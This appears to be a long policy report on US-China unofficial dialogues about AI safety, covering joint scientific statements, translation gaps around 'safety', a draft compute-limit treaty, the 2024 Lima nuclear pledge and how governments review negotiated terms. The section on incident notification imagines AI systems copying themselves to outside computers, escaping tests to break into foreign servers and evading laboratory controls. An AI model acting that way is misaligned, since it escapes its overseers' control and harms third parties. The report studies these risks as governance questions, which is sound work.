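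The London recommendations are easier to turn into policy than the earlier ones. Governments and developers would set legally binding levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release. Developers would let trusted defenders use a powerful model first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' orders. The scientists also noted that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. This makes the Ditchley demand to shut down every copy look unrealistic for such models.

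The London text omits much of the earlier programme. The scientists did not ask for registration of models, name any red lines or set a share of research spending, and they mentioned loss of control only briefly. They may have concentrated on the most urgent danger, but a threat from criminals and terrorists is also much easier for two rival governments to discuss, because neither has to accept limits on its own ambitions. R. David Edelman gave a similar reason for the survival of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

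Even here, the English and Chinese versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers people acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign networks under contract to a ministry fits the English definition but not the Chinese one. The two governments often argue about such companies, so negotiators would have to choose between the definitions. Another difference looks like a mistake. The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

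### The Consensus Agreement of October 2025

The Consensus Agreement came from a different sort of group. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation. The other seven Americans came from investment, insurance, consulting, a university, a trade association and the National Committee itself. None of them listed an AI developer as an employer. Xu Lin, chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, led a Chinese delegation with members from universities and the semiconductor industry, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also took part. The talks covered chips and mobile networks as well as AI.

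The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) makes recommendations on AI safety that are close to what the two governments could put on an agenda. The clearest is that neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This would protect something both countries value and are spending heavily on, without requiring either to slow its AI development.

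The delegations did not define "attack", so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a spy who copies a model without damaging anything. American officials may care about theft at least as much as about sabotage. In negotiations, they would also remember that neither side could enforce the 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft.

The delegations thought "interoperability of evaluation methods" could be a realistic near-term aim for testing, rather than uniform standards. Uniform standards would require both countries to use the same test and pass mark, while compatible methods would let each run its own tests and still understand the other's results. For example, both might measure how much a model helps a beginner with a laboratory task and report the result on the same scale, but set different limits for release. The scientists in Venice wanted something similar when they asked states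 to make their safety frameworks comparable and to recognise one another's.

The delegations also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that was "not subject to bilateral pressures". The condition reflects how often one side suspends official talks over an unrelated dispute. Yet no such dialogue could be fully protected from politics, because laboratories depend on their governments for visas and export permissions. It would at least include people who run advanced models, who were absent from the 2025 meeting.

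The fourth idea was a "minimally viable" governance framework. The phrase presumably comes from software companies, which often release the simplest working version of a product and improve it later. The delegations did not say what such a framework would contain. They described its purpose as ensuring trust in the wider use of AI, a more commercial aim than preventing a catastrophe. They supported joint work on red lines, without listing any, and suggested bringing Britain, Canada and Singapore into discussions of extreme risks.

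They had nothing to say about notifying each other of incidents.

### One word for safety and security

The delegations warned that the two countries use "safety" differently. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually concerns harm a system might cause by accident or through misuse, while security more often concerns deliberate threats, including theft of the system itself. The distinction is not firm even in English. According to the delegations, Americans who talk about "AI security" mostly mean cyber operations, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

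In Chinese regulation, 安全 also extends to political speech. Before launching a model, developers must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that, under the sample questions for testing models, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". A model that helpfully answers a question about Uyghur cultural exchanges could therefore fail a Chinese safety test, though an American tester would see nothing wrong with its answer.

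This matters for compatible testing, for example if each government agreed to accept the other's certificate that a model had passed its "AI safety" tests. The Chinese tests would partly measure political obedience, which Chinese regulators care about and the American tests would not cover. The simplest solution is to name the hazard in the operative clauses instead of using the term "AI safety", as the scientists in London did with cyberattacks and pathogens.

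"Control" has a similar problem. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, cites an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal in which human control apparently includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. American safety researchers normally use the word more narrowly, to mean that people can still correct a system or switch it off. Kimmel notes that words such as "secure" and "controllable" can also mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

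### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety, taken partly from an earlier paper. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people involved in track two or AI safety work. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 twice, once for feasibility (the chance that government talks on it would make meaningful progress) and once for its value in reducing serious risks.

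Both groups broadly thought cooperation was valuable, but they differed on whether it would work. The former officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had reached an understanding under Biden, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also thought the topics were more urgent.

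When Kimmel considered feasibility and value together, the leading topics were the help models might give people seeking chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The first three overlap heavily with the London statement, which also suggests that dangers from third parties are the easiest place to start.

The numbers cannot support much more than that. With seven people in a group, one person who changes a rating from 1 to 5 moves the average by more than half a point. Kimmel recruited the officials from his professional contacts, and the others from his contacts and their referrals. The officials were all American, so their answers show only what experienced Americans think China might accept. The groups may also have been biased in opposite directions. People who have sat through years of failed negotiations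 may have become too pessimistic, while people who take part in unofficial talks presumably believe that talking helps.

Still, the gap makes sense, because a track two participant has seen experts agree on a topic, while a former official has seen agreed topics disappear once ministries became involved.

### How far the agreement goes

| Extent of agreement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Often agreed, with some detail | Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities before release; keeping help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks away from criminals and terrorists; making developers show that their systems are safe |
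| Agreed only in general words | Where each red line lies; verification between states; incident reporting; an international body; what loss of control means; a minimal governance framework |
| Missing | A limit on computing power expressed as a number; a date for stopping or pausing training; one state's inspectors in the other's laboratories; a deadline for reporting an incident; explicit limits on either country's armed forces or spies |

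The ban on attacking data centres does not fit neatly into this table because it is specific, but only one group has agreed to it. Registration does not fit neatly either, because scientists asked for it three times in 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in London. The Consensus Agreement also omits it.

The red lines could in theory restrain governments, since the scientists in Beijing wrote "no AI system" and made no exception for military ones. An army that used AI to carry out damaging cyberattacks without human direction would break the fourth red line. But nobody has written that conclusion into a joint text, and if somebody had, signatories in either country might have found it much harder to sign.

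The detail in these texts falls furthest short of their ambition on verification. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly, such as independent checks that do not expose a company's trade secrets or the model itself. But Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, expects continued disputes over where to put red lines, where test data comes from and which abilities to restrain. Such disputes seem likely because an inspector can report that a model scored 60% on a virology test, but whether that score is too high is a political decision.

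### A treaty that only one side has written

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that does include numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

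The main limit concerns the total number of basic calculations, known as FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could not train an equivalent of its R1 model under them, because R1 took about four times the maximum, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. The European Union's law applies its extra duties for the largest models only from 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because training methods keep improving, so the same computing power produces more capable models.

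The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the limits. It would locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. The treaty would also prohibit some research, which is harder to detect than a data centre. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. States that did not join could face sanctions, and the coalition would, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

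No Chinese group helped write the draft, but its terms do not obviously favour the United States. China would be a founding member of the executive council with the same standing as the United States, and the Americans would give up their lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and the danger that inspections would leak sensitive information. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

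The joint texts instead assume that both countries will keep developing more powerful AI and need to make it safer as they do. Some of the scientists' early proposals, especially registration of large training runs, could be a first step towards the treaty. But a Chinese scientist who signs a statement supporting registration has not accepted a limit on the size of training runs, let alone American intelligence agencies tracking Chinese chips. The treaty also allows for disrupting other countries' AI projects, which is hard to reconcile with the Consensus Agreement's ban on attacking data centres.

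People who favour a computing limit disagree on the figure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the thresholds in proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Several of the proposals also call for regular reviews of the figure. If sympathetic researchers differ by that much, two rival governments would probably need a long negotiation to settle the threshold alone.

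### Turning "notify serious incidents" into a clause

Incident notification looks easier to agree on, because nobody has to stop building anything and each side has an obvious interest in being warned. The scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting, but they did not say what counts as an incident, who must report it or how quickly. The wording below only illustrates what a clause would need, and no dialogue has agreed to it.

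| Part of the clause | Illustrative wording | Support in the joint texts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system, without its operator's approval, has copied itself to outside computers or broken into a computer in the other country | The Beijing red lines on self-copying and cyberattacks |
| Deadline | A first notice within 24 hours of the government learning of the event, and a fuller report within 14 days | None |
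| Content | The time, the type of system, the known effects and the steps taken so far, but no model files or code | The London request to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| Recipient | One named office in each capital, which must acknowledge the notice within two hours | The Venice proposal for cooperation between safety authorities |
| Confidentiality | The recipient may use the notice only to limit harm, and the notice is not an admission of fault | None |

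The trigger avoids the word "serious", which each side would interpret to suit itself. It clearly covers a company's AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign firm's servers. It doesn't cover the same break-in when an intelligence agency orders an AI system to do it, because the operator approved the action. Neither government would sign a clause that required it to announce its own spying. But this exception weakens the clause, because a government could present a failed attack as an accident, and its rival would have good reason to suspect this when a real accident occurred.

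Other cases are harder. A laboratory might find, during a private test, that its new model can design a dangerous virus. If nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt, the illustrative trigger does not apply. Safety researchers would very much want to hear about the result, but reporting it would also reveal to a rival how advanced the laboratory was. Chinese negotiators might want to include a system that spreads political rumours on a large scale, which could well count as an incident under 安全, but American negotiators would almost certainly refuse.

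A private company will often discover an incident days before its government does, so it matters when the 24-hour deadline starts to run. If it runs from when the government finds out, a company can delay notification by keeping quiet, unless domestic law requires it to report. Counting from the incident itself would be stricter, but the operator may not realise for some time that its system was responsible. In Venice the scientists wanted states to set up domestic authorities to detect incidents before coordinating internationally, and a notification clause also needs those authorities to exist first.

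A notice is most useful if it includes enough detail for the other country to defend itself. After a break-in, that means identifying the software flaw that the AI system exploited. But the same information would let the recipient attack anyone who had not yet repaired the flaw. One compromise is to tell the software's maker first and the other government once a repair is ready, though the delay could be harmful if the AI system was still spreading.

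It is easier to name a recipient than to get an answer. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Kimmel recounts, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The clause therefore requires an acknowledgement and sends the notice to an office instead of a minister, because a technical office can confirm receipt without seeming to make a political concession. A government that wanted to show its anger could still tell the office not to reply.

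Confidentiality would probably cause the most trouble in a national review. A government that reports an accident gives its rival material for propaganda, lawsuits or new trade restrictions, so it will want strong promises of secrecy. But the receiving government may have to warn hospitals or companies whose computers are at risk, and some of them will tell others. Legislators may also object to hiding a foreign intrusion from the public. The provision that a report is not an admission of fault helps a little, but the receiving government will still have the information.

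Both governments are therefore likely to agree most readily to report incidents that the other country would discover anyway. If a company's AI agent breaks into servers in the other country, the company gives away little by saying so, because the victim will probably find the damage. Reporting that a model has evaded its controls inside a laboratory reveals much more, but it may be the only warning the other country gets. A first clause limited to accidental intrusions would leave out the laboratory case, but both governments would have fewer reasons to refuse it.

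## Did unofficial talks lead to the 2024 pledge on AI and nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), called this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. Americans and Chinese outside government had been discussing military AI since 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua began their dialogue. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in talks of this kind, says such talks made the pledge possible.

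### How an idea gets into policy

Most research on transfer concerns wars and territorial disputes. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran workshops for politically influential Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. Each side explained its needs and fears, and then both looked for ideas that took account of the other's, without bargaining. Kelman wanted participants to take what they had learned back into politics at home. In a 1995 article, he argued that the workshops had helped prepare the 1993 Oslo agreement by training people who later took part in negotiations, producing ideas that negotiators could use, and making each side readier to deal with the other. But he was judging his own workshops, and many other things also pushed the two sides towards Oslo.

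Ronald Fisher, another psychologist, gathered case studies from several conflicts in *Paving the Way* (2005). The contributors mostly credited unofficial talks with preparing for negotiations, and seldom with producing the final terms. Fisher chose cases in which the talks seemed to have helped, so his collection, like the arms control record, is biased towards successes.

Political scientist Esra Çuhadar compared unofficial Israeli-Palestinian talks on water with those on Jerusalem. She examined separately whether the talks had affected how officials negotiated and whether they had affected what officials agreed to. The distinction is useful for the Lima pledge because years of unofficial discussions might have made Chinese officials more willing to negotiate, even if none of the pledge's wording came from them.

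Peter Jones, who has organised many such dialogues, treats measuring their influence as one of the field's persistent problems. An official who adopts an outsider's idea has good reason to present it as his own, and may have forgotten where he heard it.

Ideas from unofficial talks can reach governments in several ways. A participant may join the government or a negotiating team. For example, some members of an unofficial dialogue on Tajikistan's civil war sat on the official delegations when United Nations talks opened in 1994. Participants may also brief officials, or negotiators may copy wording from an unofficial text.

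Governments can also start the process by letting non-officials try out an idea. Two Israeli academics began the Oslo talks with a senior Palestinian official. Israel's deputy foreign minister knew about the talks, and Israeli officials took over once the talks looked promising. In such cases, an idea that emerges from unofficial talks may have come from the government.

### An American policy in search of a partner

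The United States adopted the rule itself before asking China to agree. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes what happened when American officials tried to persuade others.

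In February 2023 US officials put the commitment into a draft political declaration on military AI, which they hoped many states would endorse. By November they had taken it out. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said many governments had welcomed the commitment but the subject needed much more discussion, and her department had not wanted it to become "a stumbling block".

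In a June 2023 speech, reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from ever authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision. So the American government had a policy, a text and a senior official backing the idea well before the summit at which many people expected China to accept it.

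### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Shortly before the meeting, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two sources who expected a pledge covering both nuclear warheads and autonomous weapons such as drones. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The outlet also reported signs that the Chinese were receptive, particularly on nuclear command.

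The summit produced no such pledge. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The White House did not mention AI in connection with nuclear weapons. The newspaper's sources may have been wrong, or may have known of a text that Chinese officials had not yet accepted.

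Lawfare quotes a *New York Times* report that the two governments set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, but that Sullivan would keep talking about it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official. The most important conversation about the pledge was therefore between two people who could speak for their leaders.

Lawfare offers several reasons for China's caution. The two governments had apparently held few direct talks about military AI. The offer may also have been less attractive to China because the United States already followed the rule and would have given up nothing. Chinese officials may have valued the proposal less simply because it came from a rival, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

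Unofficial talks might help with this last problem. A Chinese expert who has discussed a rule for several years can recommend it at home as a sensible precaution, without presenting it as an American request. Brookings says its own dialogue could also explore issues before governments had fully developed their positions. By 2023 this advantage applied mainly to China, because the American position was already public. But nobody has shown that a Chinese participant recommended the rule at home.

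### Geneva, May 2024

The promised talks took place six months later. BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi had agreed on them in Beijing in April 2024, and that the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration on nuclear weapons. On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". But the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that when reporters asked on 13 May whether nuclear command would be a priority at the Geneva talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm it.

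American officials expected little from the talks. One told The Washington Times (2024) that the talks would focus on the risks of advanced systems and would not aim at "any particular deliverables".

The delegations met on 14 May. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists who came:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | White House, State Department | Foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
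| Technology and the economy | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator |
| Defence | None listed | None listed |

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to the meeting to describe shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. Scott Singer (2026) describes much the same mismatch in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

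McGuire simplifies a little, since the Chinese delegation included four bodies that deal with technology or the economy, but a diplomat led it. Yang Tao, who co-chaired the meeting, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with the United States, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Before Woodside, the journalist Bill Bishop had already written that Beijing wanted an AI working group so that it could "complain about tech controls", according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*.

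Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint says the Geneva talks were not believed to have covered decisions on nuclear weapons. No defence ministry attended, which makes this more likely. Even so, *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the agreement reached later that year, but gives no evidence beyond the order of events. Sullivan is more cautious, writing that Geneva produced no significant results, although both sides identified areas of risk that needed further work.

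The meeting may still have helped indirectly by showing both governments that they could discuss AI without a public row. In June Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. According to The Washington Times, he thought China might still talk about AI in nuclear command, because both countries understood some of the dangers.

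### Lima, November 2024

The two presidents met again at Xi's hotel in Lima. Both governments reported that they wanted "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) use the same English wording for this phrase, though the surrounding text differs, so officials had almost certainly agreed on the phrase beforehand.

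| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed" the need for it | The presidents "stressed" the need for it |
| International cooperation and "AI for good for all" | Included | Included |
| The need to address AI risks and improve AI safety | Included | Left out |
| Prudent and responsible development of military AI | Included | Left out |

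The Chinese ministry published the nuclear pledge but omitted the broader commitments on AI safety and military AI that the White House attributed to both leaders. Chinese officials either had not agreed to those commitments as joint positions or chose not to publicise them at home. Someone who read only the American text would think the two sides had agreed on more than China publicly accepted.

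The pledge itself does not mention AI, but each readout links it to AI by placing it in a passage on the subject. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) inserted the words "instead of AI". In the Chinese-language report by Xinhua's 韩墨 and 杨依军, the pledge is the last clause of a sentence about AI governance.

The Lima pledge is also narrower than the American policy of 2022, which covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as the decision itself. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an incoming attack, and a president then ordered a launch, nobody would have broken the pledge, because a human made the decision. Under the American policy, a person should also have been involved in judging the warning. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic,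 according to AI Safety in China. He would prefer to build on the pledge with more detailed rules.

Sullivan told reporters that day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He presented the pledge as a basic principle that the two countries could build on. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would do anything with it.

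One reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document containing a similar rule from a meeting in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said that only China could explain its decisions. When asked whether China's position had changed during the negotiations, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

### What Shanahan and Beran can tell us

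Shanahan gives the strongest testimony that unofficial talks influenced the pledge. He told KPBS that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in track two on the same topic. He took part in discussions of military AI, so his account is good evidence that Americans and Chinese discussed AI and nuclear weapons unofficially before their leaders did.

But "only possible" is a much larger claim, because it means Sullivan and Wang would have failed without those years of dialogue. Shanahan had retired from the Air Force and gives no sign of having taken part in their negotiations. He does not name a paper, a briefing or an official who changed position. He also has an interest in crediting the talks, having spent years in such meetings. In its own summary, KPBS says only that the informal discussions helped to "tee up" the agreement.

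Sarah Beran, who worked on China in Biden's White House, had a better view of official decisions. By her account, the White House that negotiated the Lima pledge used unofficial talks on a military subject, testing ideas in track two before the two militaries resumed contact.

However, Beran was describing military contacts, and KPBS does not quote her on the nuclear pledge. If American officials used the same method for the pledge, they would have been using unofficial talks to pass on an idea the White House already had. That is useful, but it differs from the long preparation Shanahan describes.

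### What the negotiators describe

Sullivan presents the pledge as the result of official diplomacy. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would have to depart from Russia's position to agree. He denies that the pledge was low-hanging fruit, writing that "there is no such thing" with the Chinese government.

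He has also told PBS that it took "nearly a year", which would mean that negotiations began after Woodside, perhaps with the conversations between Sullivan and Wang. If it took more than a year, they would have begun before Woodside, which fits the newspaper report of a coming pledge.

In the same essay, Sullivan calls track two talks on AI valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments. He doesn't credit them with any part in the pledge, and neither does McGuire. This is only weak evidence that the talks didn't matter, because both men were writing short articles about future policy, and officials who spent a year negotiating a sentence have reasons to emphasise the negotiation. Still, if unofficial talks had been indispensable, one of the Americans closest to the subject would probably have had reason to mention them.

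The available texts also suggest that the pledge's language came from governments. The earlier American, British and French commitment was to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions leading to the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima text begins with the same words, "maintain human control", but covers less. The best-known joint text from unofficial talks at that time, the scientists' red lines of March 2024, has no rule about launching nuclear weapons. An earlier unofficial draft could exist, but nobody appears to have published one.

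### Did the pledge only restate existing policy?

The 2024 pledge largely repeated an existing US commitment. When the Geneva talks opened, Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". He told Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that the United States had already made this commitment in 2022 but China's military had not. The Chinese government therefore added to its public position with the pledge, even if it had never planned to let AI decide on a launch.

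The American government therefore did not need unofficial talks to persuade it of the rule, and Chinese leaders probably did not need persuading to keep the decision for themselves. At most, the talks helped persuade China to state the rule jointly with a rival, which it had avoided doing at Woodside and in Seoul.

That change has other plausible explanations. By November 2024 Xi was dealing with an outgoing president and wanted a calm transition. The pledge required no inspections and did not limit any weapon. Chinese officials may also have found a short sentence agreed with Biden easier to control than a longer document written with many other governments. Track two may still have contributed, but each of these explanations could account for the timing without it.

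McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. If he is right, even firm proof that unofficial talks produced the pledge would be a poor guide to their chances on a subject where countries would have to give up something they value.

### What would settle the question

Each route into policy would leave different evidence behind.

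| Route | What would establish it | What is publicly known about the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A participant joins the government | Dates of service, and a record of that person working on the pledge | Nobody has named such a person |
| Participants brief officials | A dated memo or briefing from before the governments settled the text, and an official who says it mattered | Shanahan makes a general claim but cites no briefing |
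| Negotiators borrow wording | An unofficial draft of the pledge that is older than the official ones | The closest earlier wording comes from the American, British and French governments |
| A government floats the idea through non-officials | Officials' testimony about whom they asked to raise it, and what they heard back | Beran describes this for military contacts only |

A dated document would be stronger evidence than another recollection, but it could still be misleading. Even if it showed that a Chinese expert had recommended the pledge to the foreign ministry in early 2024, the ministry might already have been drafting it. Researchers would need to know what officials thought before and after reading the advice, and whether the idea could have come from elsewhere, such as Sullivan's speech of June 2023.

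On the public evidence, American officials supplied the rule and official negotiators secured the agreement. Track two talks probably made the subject more familiar to some of the Chinese experts whom officials consulted, but Shanahan's claim that the pledge depended on them is unproven. The most useful evidence, such as a Chinese participant's note to the foreign ministry with an official's reply, would be in Beijing, because the Chinese government was the side that changed its position between Woodside and Lima.

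## How does a government review terms it did not negotiate?

The Lima pledge was easy to approve in one respect, because neither government had to change its nuclear forces to keep it. An agreement to inspect data centres or limit the training of AI models would affect companies, intelligence agencies, armed forces and trade officials. Most of them would have had no part in writing it, and many could delay or stop it.

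### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this situation as a two-level game. Negotiators from two states work out a tentative deal at one level, and each has to get it accepted at home at the other. A state's win-set is all the agreements that its domestic decision-makers would approve, so a deal has to be in both states' win-sets.

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a state needs to endorse a deal or carry it out. The decision need not be a vote, or even democratic. For example, Japan's military had a special say over a treaty limiting navies in 1930, and trade unions can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate. By this definition AI companies are reviewers too, since a limit on training would achieve little if they ignored it.

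Suppose that states A and B are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's largest data centres. A's negotiator worries about cheating and would accept four inspections or more. B's negotiator worries about spying and would accept eight or fewer. Any number from four to eight would suit both. But when the negotiators go home, A's ministries insist on at least six inspections and B's allow at most five, so no number is acceptable to both governments.

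Adding a second issue can restore a range of terms that both sides accept. If A's ministries mainly want early warning of trouble, they might accept five inspections instead of six in return for a promise to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours. If B's ministries think the promise places little burden on them, they will still allow five inspections, and both sides can accept five inspections plus incident reports.

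| Stage | A accepts | B accepts | Open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators alone | 4 or more | 8 or fewer | 4 to 8 |
| After the ministries' review | 6 or more | 5 or fewer | Nothing |
| With incident reports added | 5 or more | 5 or fewer | 5 |

This works only because the two sides value incident reports differently. If B's ministries thought the reports would expose as much as an extra inspection, they would lower their limit to four, and there would again be no deal.

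Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices. He found that a powerful minority inside each of the main governments already wanted what the other governments were demanding, and that the summit helped that minority win. A Chinese offer to test Chinese AI models might similarly help American officials who already favour compulsory testing.

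For the same reason, a divided government can be easier to reach a deal with than a united one. Suppose that, of 100 officials, 45 would accept only an incident channel, 45 would accept only shared testing, and 10 would accept either. Each proposal would then beat "no deal" by 55 to 45. If instead 90 would accept only the channel and 10 would accept either, shared testing would lose by 90 to 10.

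Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate their constraints at home. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American side repeatedly warned that 67 senators would have to like the result. In our example, B's negotiator gains if A believes from the start that B's ministries allow no more than five inspections, because that leaves only four or five to discuss. But if A's negotiator also claims that six is the minimum, the talks fail. Putnam adds that negotiators are often badly misinformed about politics on the other side, so they may not be able to tell a real constraint from a bluff.

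Once two governments have agreed on a text, neither can change it without reopening the talks, since both must approve the same words. A ministry can drop a clause from an unofficial text before official talks begin, but one side may have accepted the other terms only in exchange for that clause.

Putnam begins by assuming that a negotiator has no preferences of their own and only wants a deal that will pass at home. He later drops this assumption and notes that leaders can benefit from the publicity of a summit without seeking a serious agreement. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses new archival research to challenge Putnam's theory.

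### Ten chances to refuse

Suppose that five bodies on each side must approve a deal, and that each independently has an 80% chance of approving it. The chance that all five on one side approve is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that all ten approve is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the deal to have an even chance of approval by all ten, each body would have to be about 93% likely to approve.

Real bodies do not decide independently. Officials in the same capital read much of the same intelligence, follow the same news and work for the same leader. Negotiators also know who is likely to object and draft terms with those people in mind. If the five bodies on each side always reached the same decision, the chance that both sides approve would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

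Support from the leaders changes the calculation further. Suppose both leaders back the deal and each body then becomes 98% likely to go along with it. The chance that all ten approve rises to about 82%. If each leader is only 80% likely to back the deal, and nothing passes without both, the overall chance is about 52%, still nearly five times the original figure.

Leaders can also reject terms that their advisers support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff initially favoured Nitze's package in 1982, but Reagan decided against it. A leader who accepts terms may be unable to carry them out, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". His examples include the US Congress's failure to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. The other side may find it hard to tell involuntary defection from deliberate cheating.

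The 80% is not fixed either. Reviewers compare a deal with no deal, so they refuse more readily when they think nothing bad will happen without one. An AI accident that frightened both governments could make the same text acceptable to people who had rejected it a month earlier.

### Review in Washington

Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority, so a proposal would have to pass through several offices that each understand part of it.

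| What reviewers must judge | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the technical terms make sense | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Several institutes, none with clear authority |
| The effect on cyber operations and intelligence | National Security Agency, other cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security, the armed forces |
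| The effect on industry | Commerce Department | Planning commission, industry ministry |
| Relations with the other country | State Department, with the Treasury leading the 2026 talks | Foreign ministry |
| Whether to accept | The president | Xi and the party leadership |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience in testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models, but the arrangements are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

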